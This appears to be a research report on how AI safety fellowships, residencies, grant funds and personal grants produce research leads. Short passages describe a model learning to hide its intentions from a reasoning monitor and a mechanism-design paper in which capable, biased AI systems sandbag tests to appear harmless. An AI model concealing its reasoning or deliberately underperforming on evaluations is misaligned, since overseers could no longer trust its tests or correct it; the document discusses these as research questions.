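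To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each group needs roughly 16/d² people, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.4 would take 100 people in each group, or two MATS cohorts in total. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take 400 in each, or eight cohorts in total, which is nearly three years of fellows.

The fellowship could also avoid the objection to assigning mentors at random. Each applicant would list several mentors they would be equally happy to work with, and a lottery would choose among them. The mentors would also take the forecasting test. If fellows improved more when the lottery gave them a mentor with a high score, that would be good evidence that judgement passes from mentor to fellow.

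The test would measure how well people predict results and rank proposals, and a fellow could improve at both without learning to choose an agenda. So reviewers who don't know which group each fellow was in should reassess the fellows' work after five years, and preferably after ten, given how late the prizewinners' students pulled ahead. If the practice and the mentors made no difference by then, and first-week scores still predicted who was leading good work, programmes should move most of their training budget into finding people.

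## Do fellowships and residencies produce leads?

At most AI safety fellowships, a mentor chooses the question, or narrows it to a few, before the fellow arrives. The fellow then learns to run experiments, interpret them and write a paper. This is good training for a contributor, but it involves few of the decisions a lead has to make. A programme is more likely to train leads if participants choose their own question, stay long enough to find out whether they chose well, and get some help to carry on afterwards.

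MATS's standard fellowship is fairly typical. MATS has announced that its next winter programme will last 12 weeks and pay $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. Applicants choose the mentors they want to work with, and each mentor ranks their applicants.

The Anthropic Fellows Program gives fellows slightly more choice, because mentors pitch several ideas and each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor. Anthropic first planned a six-month programme for 10 to 15 people, but it now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time. Those are good results for a programme meant to find contributors, but many of these fellows went straight from working on a mentor's project to working on a lab's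 agenda.

OpenAI's pilot fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, get credits for the company's models, and are expected to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They don't get access to internal systems, and such access is one of the main reasons leads join labs.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Who chooses the question | Stated aim |
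|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | Mostly the mentor | Train safety researchers and founders |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Mentor proposes, fellow chooses and shapes | Speed up safety research and develop talent |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend | Fellow, working closely with a mentor | Support independent research and develop talent |
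| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 a year | Resident | Long-term research that reduces catastrophic risk |

Anthropic's stipend works out to about $200,000 a year, based on the figure in *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026). A resident at MATS may therefore earn no more than a newcomer at Anthropic.

Some programmes train people to run things rather than to do research. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, has a field-building track in its Astra Fellowship, where Zurek spent six months. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* she credits the track with giving her a mentor and contacts, and says she can't imagine entering that work from outside the field without a similar opportunity. MATS added a shorter, ten-week track for founders and field-builders to its autumn 2026 fellowship.

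Incubators such as Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab help people found organisations, which puts them in charge immediately. But applicants usually need credibility first, and Zurek notes that people mostly gain it through the research programmes. Incubators may therefore depend on leads whom others have trained. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that most programmes select for research ability and that jobs running organisations then tend to go to former researchers. Zurek guesses that the number of new AI safety organisations each year is in the low tens, and that perhaps only a few of them have much impact. She found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders.

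### The MATS Residency

The MATS Residency is the clearest attempt so far to give people practice at leading. Applications opened on 25 August 2026 and close on 31 October, and MATS plans to take up to 30 residents a year. The first residents will start in early 2027, so the programme has no results yet.

Residents pursue their own agendas from offices in London, Berkeley or Washington, and get as much computing power as MATS thinks the research needs. Advisors from labs and government institutes comment on the work but don't supervise it, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. MATS reviews progress about every 12 weeks. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes three tracks, each addressing a different obstacle.

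Bridge is for experienced people who don't yet know the field well or have no record in it that employers would recognise. They may be professors on sabbatical, specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, or former MATS fellows who can't join a lab yet. They get six months to two years to build that record, and a placement desk helps them look for jobs.

Anchor is for researchers who have an agenda but no employer who would let them pursue it. They work as staff researchers for up to two years, with a larger review after 12 months. MATS recommends this track to people whose main difficulty is "scaling my ideas without becoming a manager". The field needs people like that, but they won't do much to ease the shortage of supervisors.

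Incubation is for people founding a new agenda, and often an organisation to pursue it. They had few options in 2024, when yams and colleagues found that small organisations had little use for another Connector. Teams can apply, and MATS holds a workshop on funding after participants' first block of work. According to MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*, applicants must state what they will test in the first 90 days and what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop. The rule is sensible because people find it much easier to name the conditions for stopping before they have spent three months on a project.

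The Residency resembles the year-long trials that Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer, and its pay falls within the range he suggested per person. If 30 residents each stayed for a year at the middle of the pay range, their salaries would cost $6.6 million, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving plans to spend in 2026. Nobody knows whether a third of them would become leads who otherwise wouldn't have, but if they did, the field would gain ten leads a year. It may have only 60 to 120 now, so that would be an increase of 8% to 17%.

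One reason for doubt is that MATS may choose people who would have become leads anyway. It doesn't require a PhD or publications, but all applicants need two references, and for Anchor both must come from people who have directly supervised or evaluated their work. A researcher who has never worked with anyone MATS trusts will be at a disadvantage. But MATS also asks applicants what they would do if they weren't accepted. If reviewers favour people who would otherwise have to give up alignment research, the programme will add more leads than we would expect from its salaries alone.

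Independence also has a drawback, because Connectors need other people to criticise their first ideas. A resident who stays for two years gets about eight reviews, one every 12 weeks. Anchor residents also check in with a peer every two weeks, though the peer may be no better than the resident at noticing that an agenda has gone wrong.

### What the alumni figures count

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded organisations. Zurek gives the same figures for people who took part before 2025. Neither figure measures how many alumni became leads. The 80% includes heads of teams as well as people who run evaluations on someone else's team.

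Such a figure can include people in very different situations. In an earlier MATS survey, from 2024, 78% of the 72 alumni who replied from the first four programmes said they were working on alignment, but only 49% had a job or internship in it. The other 29% were doing research independently. The spring 2024 extension let some fellows continue their research after the main programme. Within five months, 61% of these fellows were working full-time on AI safety, but MATS found that 17% had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but there was no clear case of anyone doing so. One had co-founded Decode Research. Labs and nonprofits have hired many more people since then, so current fellows probably do better.

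Only 46% of alumni answered the 2024 survey, and people with good news are more likely to reply. If half of those who didn't reply were working on alignment, the share among all alumni was 63%, and if none of them were, it was 36%.

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* collected 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships and also found that around 80% of them were working in AI safety. Clay calls this a rough indication because he judged by eye what counted as safety work. The sample was limited to people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn and included some current fellows, both of which may push the figure up. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship, so the number of fellows who finish in a year overstates the number of new people.

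The 10% who founded organisations are closer to what the field is short of. MATS had trained 446 fellows when it published the figure, so at most about 45 of them are founders. If half of these direct research, former MATS fellows might make up between a fifth and two fifths of all the leads in the field, which would be impressive for a programme that started in the winter of 2021–22. The share could be lower, because some co-founders handle money and operations, some organisations have closed or joined others, and a startup may mostly be building a product.

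Individual cases show that some alumni do lead. Hobbhahn said that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus thought that something like developmental interpretability, the agenda his organisation pursues, would probably have appeared without MATS, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. The 2024 survey doesn't distinguish alumni who lead from those who join someone else's team. One respondent described spending nearly all their time on research, building a team at their own organisation and mentoring, which is what a lead does. Another was about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic.

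MATS has records of its mentors and former fellows, so it could produce a better measure by publishing how many former fellows now mentor and how many of those run a group. It doesn't seem to have done so.

In a 2025 survey, 32 MATS alumni credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills. Another 30 answers mentioned a stronger CV, 24 mentioned professional connections, and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. People could give more than one answer, but the last three, which are mostly about becoming known to employers, together came up more than twice as often as skills. This fits the view that funding and hiring rules hold people back. A fellowship can solve that problem for someone without improving their judgement.

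### The missing comparison group

Even an accurate count of alumni who lead wouldn't show how many became leads because of the programme. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. The figure that worried her most was from MATS's 2024 alumni survey, in which 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined would often have found another way into the field.

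Programmes also select strictly. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for summer 2026, a rate of 5.7%. Zurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. These rates exaggerate the difficulty for any one person, because people apply to several programmes. Someone who applies to five, with a 3% chance at each, has about a 14% chance of at least one offer if the decisions are independent. But a programme that picks one applicant in 20 should expect good results even if it teaches its participants nothing. The effect of training is harder to separate from selection for leads than for contributors, because a record of independent work helps people get in and also makes them more likely to lead later.

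But selection is imprecise. An internal analysis by MATS (2026) found that application materials explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not who did well, partly because everyone admitted had fairly high scores, which left little variation to study. Even so, the last applicant to get an offer and the first to miss out are probably about equally good, which makes a fair comparison easier.

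Thomas-Walters suggests comparing those two groups. MATS has a convenient comparison group in the 63 people whom mentors ranked for summer 2026 but who went on the waiting list instead of getting an offer. Comparing them with the 126 fellows could reliably detect a difference of about 19 percentage points in the share who later work in AI safety. Fewer people become leads, so comparing how many do would require a larger sample. To detect a difference between 10% of fellows and 5% of the waiting list becoming leads, MATS would need to follow about 580 fellows and 290 people from the waiting list. With three cohorts of this size a year, it would have enough people in less than two years, though it might then have to wait another five years for them to become leads.

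Ryan Kidd of MATS doubted in the comments that admissions experiments were worthwhile. He said the most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he thought giving them weaker fellows would waste their time when the field may have only a few years. He also said MATS mainly tries to speed up people who would have joined the field anyway. These are reasonable objections to admitting fellows by lottery, but they don't apply to following up applicants MATS has already rejected.

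A harder objection came from a reader who had worked with ML4Good, which runs training camps. He said a programme exists mostly for its best three participants, who he thought would often achieve more than everyone else combined. MATS staff have also found it plausible that the top one to five fellows in a cohort account for most of its impact. Comparing applicants near the cut-off leaves out these top participants. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to people near the cut-off.

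Both could be right about contributors, but the reader has the better argument about leads. Future leads are probably concentrated near the top of the ranking, so a comparison at the bottom could show no effect on leadership even if the programme had transformed a few people's careers. MATS could also follow highly ranked applicants who turned down a place, but many will have declined because they had a better offer.

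### When a fellowship repays its mentors

Some people object that fellowships use up the supervision they are meant to create. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, all of whom will need mentors during the programme and supervisors when they get jobs. Kidd himself says that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. Programmes can't solve this by accepting just any mentor, because alumni in the 2024 survey got less from mentors who were inexperienced or very busy.

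Finding more applicants doesn't seem to help much either. According to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, the number of applicants grew from 878 to 2,210 over four cohorts. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each cohort, though MATS doesn't yet have ratings for the latest and largest. There is no sign that a larger applicant pool produced better fellows, but mentors may be rating fellows against the average of their own cohort, which would hide any improvement.

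A rough calculation shows how many fellows must start leading sooner for a fellowship to produce as much supervision time as it uses. Suppose a mentor spends 30 hours on each fellow, including selection, and an employed junior researcher needs two hours of supervision a week, or 92 hours over a working year. A lead who supervises four juniors then provides 368 hours a year. If everyone in the fellowship would have entered the field anyway, it makes up for the mentors' hours when 30/368, or about 8%, of the fellows start to lead a year earlier than they would have. So if MATS speeds people up, as Kidd says, the mentors' time is probably well spent.

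Bringing new people into the field takes longer to pay off, because they need supervision for years before they can give any. The number of years until the programme has returned all the supervision it used is

T + (h + c × s × T) / (c × r × S)

where T is the years a person needs before leading, h the mentor's hours per fellow, c the share of fellows who enter the field only because of the programme, s the hours of supervision a junior needs each year, r the share of these extra people who go on to lead, and S the hours a lead supplies each year.

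If c is 30%, r is a half and T is five years, each fellow takes up 30 + 138 = 168 hours of supervision on average. From the sixth year, each gives back about 55 hours a year, so the programme breaks even after eight years, or in 2034 for fellows who finished in 2026. If people can lead after two years, it breaks even after three and a half. Changing c has much less effect, and cutting it to 10% adds only about a year to the original eight. These numbers are assumptions, and they leave out the research that fellows do, which may justify the mentors' time on its own. But for the next few years, a fellowship that brings in new people will probably make supervisors harder to find.

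Programmes can reduce the demands on mentors by giving them help. MATS employs research managers, who meet fellows regularly and keep projects moving. In the winter of 2023–24, the median mentor reported that this had gained them four productive hours and let them accomplish 10% more. Mentors also thought they had become 18% better at mentoring. That is only their own impression, but it suggests a fellowship may train supervisors most directly by letting less experienced researchers mentor. AI Safety Camp does more of this than MATS, because it has lower requirements for project leads and expects them to learn as they go. Their teams presumably get worse guidance in the meantime.

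The Residency will probably need far less supervision. If advisors spend ten hours on each review, a resident who stays for two years will take about 80 hours of their time, less than a junior employee needs in one year. Residents are also experienced, so those who turn out to be good leads could start supervising as soon as they finish. MATS doesn't require them to, and some will have chosen Anchor because they don't want to manage anyone.

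## Can senior researchers from other fields take over leadership?

Experienced researchers from other fields have already had much of the practice that fellows lack. A professor who has run a laboratory for twenty years has chosen dozens of projects and seen many of them fail. If such people could lead alignment research soon after arriving, the field wouldn't have to wait for today's fellows to gain that experience. MATS designed the Residency's Bridge track with them in mind. But some of their judgement may not carry over to alignment.

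### What carries over and what doesn't

Skill in experimental design carries over well. A neuroscientist who has spent years checking whether a signal comes from the brain or from the equipment will quickly ask whether the model's preference for owls came from the numbers or from a leak in the data. Supervision skills carry over too, since the signs that a student is stuck are much the same in any field. Senior people also know how to raise money, and funders respond to them.

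Senior researchers from other fields usually lack knowledge of threat models, the detailed accounts of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm, and of what others have already tried. Suppose a newcomer proposes to penalise a model during training whenever a monitor detects bad intentions in its written reasoning. The monitor will soon flag fewer problems, but the model may only have learned to keep its intentions out of the text, which would leave its developers worse off than before. A brilliant statistician could spend a year on this sensible-sounding idea before finding out why alignment researchers are wary of it.

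In 2024 yams and colleagues judged that hiring Connectors from outside the field was nearly impossible. They wrote that the best training by far for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it. They thought Iterators from outside were easier to hire but could still need six months or more to catch up. Amplifiers needed the least preparation, and organisations often did well with ones who had barely encountered AI safety. Even so, too few were arriving from other fields to meet demand.

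The judgement about Connectors applies to people an organisation could hire from the general job market, so it doesn't cover a famous scientist who brings their own money and staff and doesn't need to be hired. It also doesn't rule out a professor becoming a Connector after a couple of years of study, which would still be much faster than training a new graduate.

### Yoshua Bengio and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio had a long career in machine learning before he turned to safety. He won the Turing Award and founded Mila, an AI research institute in Québec. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, he signed an open letter in 2023 that warned of a risk of extinction from AI, and in June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build safer systems. In between, he led an international report on AI safety, and he must have become familiar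 with most of the field's threat models through that work.

So he spent about two years on the subject before founding an organisation to work on it. That fits the claim that people learn to reason about AI safety by doing it, but it is much less than five years.

His standing made it easier to raise money and hire. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero began with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Many of its researchers have connections to Mila. Most newcomers with an agenda have no institute to recruit from, so they would have to compete for the few experienced alignment researchers.

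LawZero's agenda is also new. Bengio wants to build a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how likely things are to be true and has no goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the main theoretical result so far, from a paper his team released in July. The training would teach the system to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. It would also never reward the system for the effects of its answers on the world, so the system would have no reason to manipulate anyone. Separate code that people can inspect would handle any actions and withhold answers that look too risky.

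Bengio's team argues that serious harm would require the system to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and that nothing in the training pushes it towards that. Under the conditions they state, the chance of accidentally producing a dangerous system is therefore extremely small. But nobody has yet shown that those conditions hold for a system as capable as the best commercial models. That matters because Bengio says that a system monitoring an AI agent must be at least as smart as the agent.

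In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for computing power, more researchers and an office in Berlin. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts LawZero's launch funding at $40 million, which is probably the same $30 million converted to Canadian dollars, so the new commitment could be more than seven times as large. The ministers who announced it talked about national control over AI as well as safety. The funding is better evidence of Bengio's standing than of the quality of his agenda.

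Bengio has become a research lead in alignment, so MATS's description, "nearly impossible," doesn't apply to everyone from outside the field. But he came from machine learning, the field closest to alignment, and hardly anyone else has his reputation.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tried to attract a larger number of less famous outsiders. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

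UK AISI designed the Alignment Project fund for people who had never considered alignment. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* presents the open problems as questions for particular disciplines, so an economist can go straight to the part written for economists. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to complete a full proposal with a research sponsor, who could presumably tell them what they had missed.

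Supplying the missing knowledge this way takes little time. If sponsors spent two hours a week on each of the 101 shortlisted proposals, they spent about 800 hours in total, or 13 for every project that won a grant. The earlier calculation for fellowships used 30 hours per fellow, and most fellows aren't ready to lead research. The institute also offers winners an alignment expert to discuss ideas with during the project, which would add to the hours.

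UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The field may have only 60 to 120 research leads, so a large number of people who don't lead alignment research are willing to propose a direction for it. Some applicants already worked in the field, including LawZero, which won a grant. But even if all 67 technical organisations in the 2025 headcount had applied, about 400 of the institutions would not have been in that headcount. Many of these are probably universities whose staff already did some related work, which the headcount is known to miss.

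Willingness to propose a direction doesn't show that the direction is good. The institute shortlisted only about one in eight applications, after assessing relevance, feasibility, originality, usefulness and the team. It hasn't said which of these criteria the rest failed to meet. If most rejected applicants misunderstood the problem, that would support MATS's view that outsiders lack the necessary context, but if most proposals were relevant and came from unknown teams, that would support the view that funders' rules create the shortage.

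The first selection was also quick, as the guidance allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist. With ten assessors, that would leave about half an hour per application, which is little time to judge an unfamiliar idea from a stranger.

Sixty projects won grants, averaging £450,000 each if they shared the whole £27 million. The winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* names three established Stanford professors among the winners. One, Ben Van Roy, plans a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. He is also working with John Duchi and Ramesh Johari on what data an AI agent would need to reflect people's honest preferences.

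Another Stanford project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, shows how applying a tool from another field can depend on knowledge of alignment. They work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Several different models can fit the same training data, and it's hard to predict which one today's optimisers will reach. Silverstein helped develop an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test whether it works at a useful scale and whether it can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. Expertise in optimisation should help a great deal with the first question, but the second requires someone who knows what a misaligned solution looks like and whether it tends to be simpler.

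UK AISI said in February that applications for another round would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Someone who narrowly missed out and spent the spring learning about alignment therefore has to look elsewhere for money.

### What the first grants have produced

Two papers from September 2026 acknowledge money from the fund. Coefficient Giving also funded one of them, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which is about midtraining, the stage between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and the later adjustment of its behaviour. OpenAI had already published work on using this stage for alignment, so the paper looks more like a contribution to an existing agenda than a new direction from another discipline.

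The other paper is a better test of what outsiders can add. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are economists who study mechanism design, the theory of setting rules so that people with private information and their own aims still do what the designer wants. Auctions are the usual example. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this theory to AI systems whose aims and abilities are unknown. A preliminary version was published a little over six months after the grants were announced.

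In their simplest examples, the best action depends on a fact about the world, θ, that the AI can learn about and the human can't see. If the AI takes action a, the payoffs are:

H: −(a − θ)²

AI: −(a − θ − b)²

Here b is the AI's bias, which is zero for an aligned system. An AI that knows θ and can choose freely will choose θ + b, giving the human a loss of b². If the human instead fixes the action in advance at the average value of θ, the average loss is the variance of θ. Given only these two options, the human should let the AI choose when b² is smaller than the variance, so a somewhat biased AI is worth using if it knows enough that the human doesn't.

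But the human doesn't know b, and might use tests to learn about it. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a capable AI can pretend to be weak, which alignment researchers call sandbagging, but that a weak one can't pretend to be capable. The value of tests then depends on whether the more capable systems are more or less biased. If they are less biased, the human can give more freedom to systems that pass harder tests, and do as well as if each system's bias and ability were known, because the more biased systems would like that freedom but can't pass the tests. If the more capable systems are more biased, they can fail on purpose and look like harmless weak systems. Testing is then useless, and the human can do no better than give every system the same set of permitted actions.

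This result is useful because developers decide how much freedom to give a model partly on the basis of tests. Someone who has spent years testing models might still question the assumption that weak systems can't look capable, since a weak model can look capable if it saw a test's answers during training. The mistake would matter most when developers give a system more freedom because it passed a hard test.

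The economists call their examples deliberately stylised and hope they will lead to more serious experiments, which someone else may have to direct. They also had help with context, since Andrew Koh lists both Google DeepMind and Columbia University as affiliations. Their paper suggests that senior outsiders can bring a new direction into alignment within months if they work with somebody who knows the field. It's too early to tell whether these economists will guide other people in that direction or return to research on auctions.

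### Searching consultancies for research talent

Coefficient Giving also funded a search for technical talent in industry. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered consulting in machine learning. These firms had about 3.27 million employees in total. The researchers estimated that 1,121 of them could do difficult technical work for AI safety, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. That is about 0.03% of the employees, although the paper's discussion says roughly 0.01%.

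They made the estimate from LinkedIn profiles, using three keyword filters and three language models to classify people. To check the method, two reviewers rated 585 profiles by hand. The combined classifier recognised 79% of the people the reviewers had accepted and rejected 93% of the others. But wrongly accepting 7% of 3.27 million people would produce about 240,000 false matches, compared with fewer than 900 real ones. The researchers corrected for this by assuming in advance how common such people are in firms of each size, so the final figure depends heavily on those assumptions. The method also found only nine machine learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which the researchers call implausible.

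The work trial is more convincing. Schons and colleagues contacted 97 companies, of which 20 applied and eight took part. Each had three days to extend an existing codebase with a method for removing knowledge from a model in stages. Three companies scored above 90% and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional one, and three failed. AI agents built on two models from the summer of 2025 scored between 30% and 40%, though newer models would probably do much better. More than half of the companies contacted weren't among the 403, so the trial can't show what share of consultancies would pass.

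The search found capable contributors but wasn't designed to find leads. Its definition of talent covers training models, turning a specification into code, finding out why training went wrong and understanding papers, but not choosing a question. One of the keyword filters counted words such as "leader", "management" and "chief" against a candidate. During the trials, the researchers noticed that even highly competent consultancies preferred to have an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, decide what the work should achieve.

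Hiring all these people would therefore make leads scarcer. At five to ten people per lead, 1,121 new contributors would need about 110 to 220 leads, roughly twice as many as the field may have. The consultancies' own managers could handle the weekly supervision, which would somewhat reduce the number of leads needed.

### Mentors who discourage unfamiliar methods

Researchers who do have a direction may find that the field distrusts their methods. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (*Studying People to Study AI*, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, such as experiments on how people come to rely on a chatbot. Researchers in every discipline said they would value doing more of this research than they currently did. But technical researchers favoured it less strongly than those who study AI's effects on society, and they collaborated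 across disciplines less than any other group.

Several interviewees described mentors who acted as gatekeepers. One had mentors who opposed working with human subjects at all. A doctoral student whose advisor cared mainly about benchmarks tried to fit in work that seemed important while making the PhD look like ordinary AI research. A third interviewee, in a theoretical group, avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would take her, as a woman, less seriously for doing them.

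Bo and colleagues found that these pressures most affect junior researchers, who depend on one advisor. A psychologist with a permanent job doesn't need a mentor's permission, but still needs collaborators, reviewers and funders who accept the method. Funders may unintentionally discourage such people. For example, the researchers say the Alignment Project's technical framing could deter people from proposing human research, although the fund has supported projects in cognitive science.

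Some of the resistance is reasonable. Even interviewees who supported human research complained that many existing studies were too poorly designed to answer their research questions. Human studies are also expensive. One interviewee needed about $300,000 for an experiment, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. A lead with limited money might sensibly choose the benchmark. People who agreed to an interview were probably keener on human research than most of the field, so sceptics had less chance to explain their views.

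### What a move costs the researcher

How much a researcher stands to lose by moving into alignment depends mostly on whether they have to give up their old job. A professor with a grant from the Alignment Project keeps their salary, title and students. At worst they lose a few years of progress in their old subject. An industry researcher who becomes a MATS resident could take a large pay cut and would have no guaranteed job at the end.

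Lost standing is harder to quantify. Employers in AI safety usually don't know a neuroscientist's referees, so the referees' praise counts for little. A neuroscientist who joins a lab as an ordinary team member at 50 may also take direction from someone much younger. Some people won't mind this, but others will reasonably prefer to stay where their judgement is already respected.

The survey by Bo and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that career risks matter less than people might expect. On a scale from 0 to 4, researchers rated lack of time at 2.6 as a barrier to human research, lack of funding at 2.3 and harm to their careers at only 0.9. But they all worked in the field already, so the survey missed anyone who had stayed away because of the career risks.

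The same problem affects the individual cases. Bengio and the economists are visible because they produced something. A physicist who spends a year on alignment, finds nothing useful to do and returns to physics will rarely announce it, and nobody seems to have counted such people. The grants that require researchers to give up the least also make it easiest to leave, since their old jobs are still there when the money runs out.

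UK AISI could find out how often this happens by checking which of its 60 teams were new to alignment and what they are doing two years after their grants end. If 15 of the new teams had stayed in the field and were guiding other researchers, the fund would have increased the number of leads by between an eighth and a quarter. The £27 million fund would have spent £1.8 million per new lead, and that money would also have paid for the research from all 60 projects. If nearly all of the new teams had returned to their old subjects, the fund would have paid for some good papers but done little about the shortage.

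## Can researchers on personal grants become leads?

An independent researcher lives on a personal grant and, unlike a professor funded by the Alignment Project, has no employer to go back to. They propose a project, a funder pays them for some months, and they apply again, to the same funder or another, before the money runs out. Nobody tells them what to work on in the meantime. They have to choose a research question before the first payment arrives, which a contributor at a lab may wait years to do.

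Personal grants require little paperwork. Applicants for Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* write a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, and Coefficient aims to answer within six weeks. The application for one of BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* takes about 45 minutes, and BlueDot decides in about two weeks. Its grantees work full-time on their plan and send a short update every week.

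The grantee carries most of the risk. Under BlueDot's agreement, the grantee is not an employee, worker or contractor, so they must handle their own taxes and presumably their own pension. If they find a full-time job, they return whatever is left of the grant. Coefficient asks grantees to report any other income and may then reduce or shorten the grant. These terms are reasonable for someone on the way to a job, but they make it harder to keep some paid work as a safety net.

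### The money available since 2022

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021) that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the best source of money for this kind of work in late 2021. He expected to make about $90,000 that year. Each application took him about a day, and he usually had an answer in a month. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, counts more than 820 grants since 2017 worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000.

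The LTFF is closing in 2026. One of its managers explained in *Closing the LTFF* that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that many of the most exciting grants, including grants to individuals, were legally complex. Those grants took disproportionate time and created risks for the fund's host charity. About a quarter of the remaining money will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which starts with roughly $1 million. Most of the rest will go through *Lightcone Commons* (2026), a new platform on which several donors share applications and split the cost of grants they all like.

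Newer funders have also appeared. In 2023, Manifund started a regranting programme that gives people it trusts a budget to hand out as they see fit. Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn were regrantors in 2025. The table shows the main funding options for individuals in 2026.

| Funder | Usual size of grant | Time to a decision | What an applicant should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, career transition | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 2 weeks | Full-time work with weekly updates |
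| Coefficient Giving, career development | Depends on the applicant's budget | About 6 weeks | Other income may reduce the grant |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Usually below $150,000 | No target published yet | Individuals can apply at any time |
| *Lightcone Commons* | Depends on the donors | 2 to 5 months | A new round every three months |
| Manifund, regrants | $5,000 to $50,000 | Often days | A regrantor has to back the project |

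At least five of the eleven funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) have started making grants since 2022, but most of the new money isn't for individuals. The bulletin's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, and the LTFF, Manifund, BlueDot and Lightcone Commons account for only about 2% of that. Many of the estimates are guesses, and counting Coefficient's career grants would raise the share. BlueDot has also exceeded its $4 million estimate, with the totals in BlueDot Impact's *Grants* coming to nearly $12 million. The bulletin starts in 2025, so it can't be used to measure how much personal grants have grown since 2022.

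The purpose of the grants matters as much as their number. Coefficient and BlueDot mainly want to help people change careers. EA Funds argues the field is short of organisations and hopes small early grants will help people start more. Someone who wants to spend five years alone on one agenda doesn't fit either aim very well, although BlueDot accepts sustained independent work as a goal.

### Practice at choosing questions

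Wentworth argues that alignment suits independent researchers because the field doesn't yet have the right concepts for its problem, and so needs people who aren't committed to existing organisations' strategies. He advises applicants to start with two questions associated with the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in the field, and how are you going to solve them? He thought most people who could answer both clearly would get funding.

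A fellow who joins a mentor's project can do good work for months without answering either question. An independent researcher has to answer both in public, and again at every grant renewal, which gives them practice at choosing an agenda.

The route was also open to people without contacts. As Wentworth understood the LTFF's approach, an applicant needed an unusually clear proposal, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed they understood the problem. He expected most newcomers to rely on their writing, which anyone can publish from anywhere.

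Wentworth once compared views with Evan Hubinger, who did evaluate grant applications. They expected to rank the same applications very differently but to agree on which ones deserved any money. There was enough money to fund a project that only one of the two men believed in. Within three years, funders were telling MATS that they preferred established directions, so Wentworth may have been describing an unusually generous period.

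### Working without colleagues

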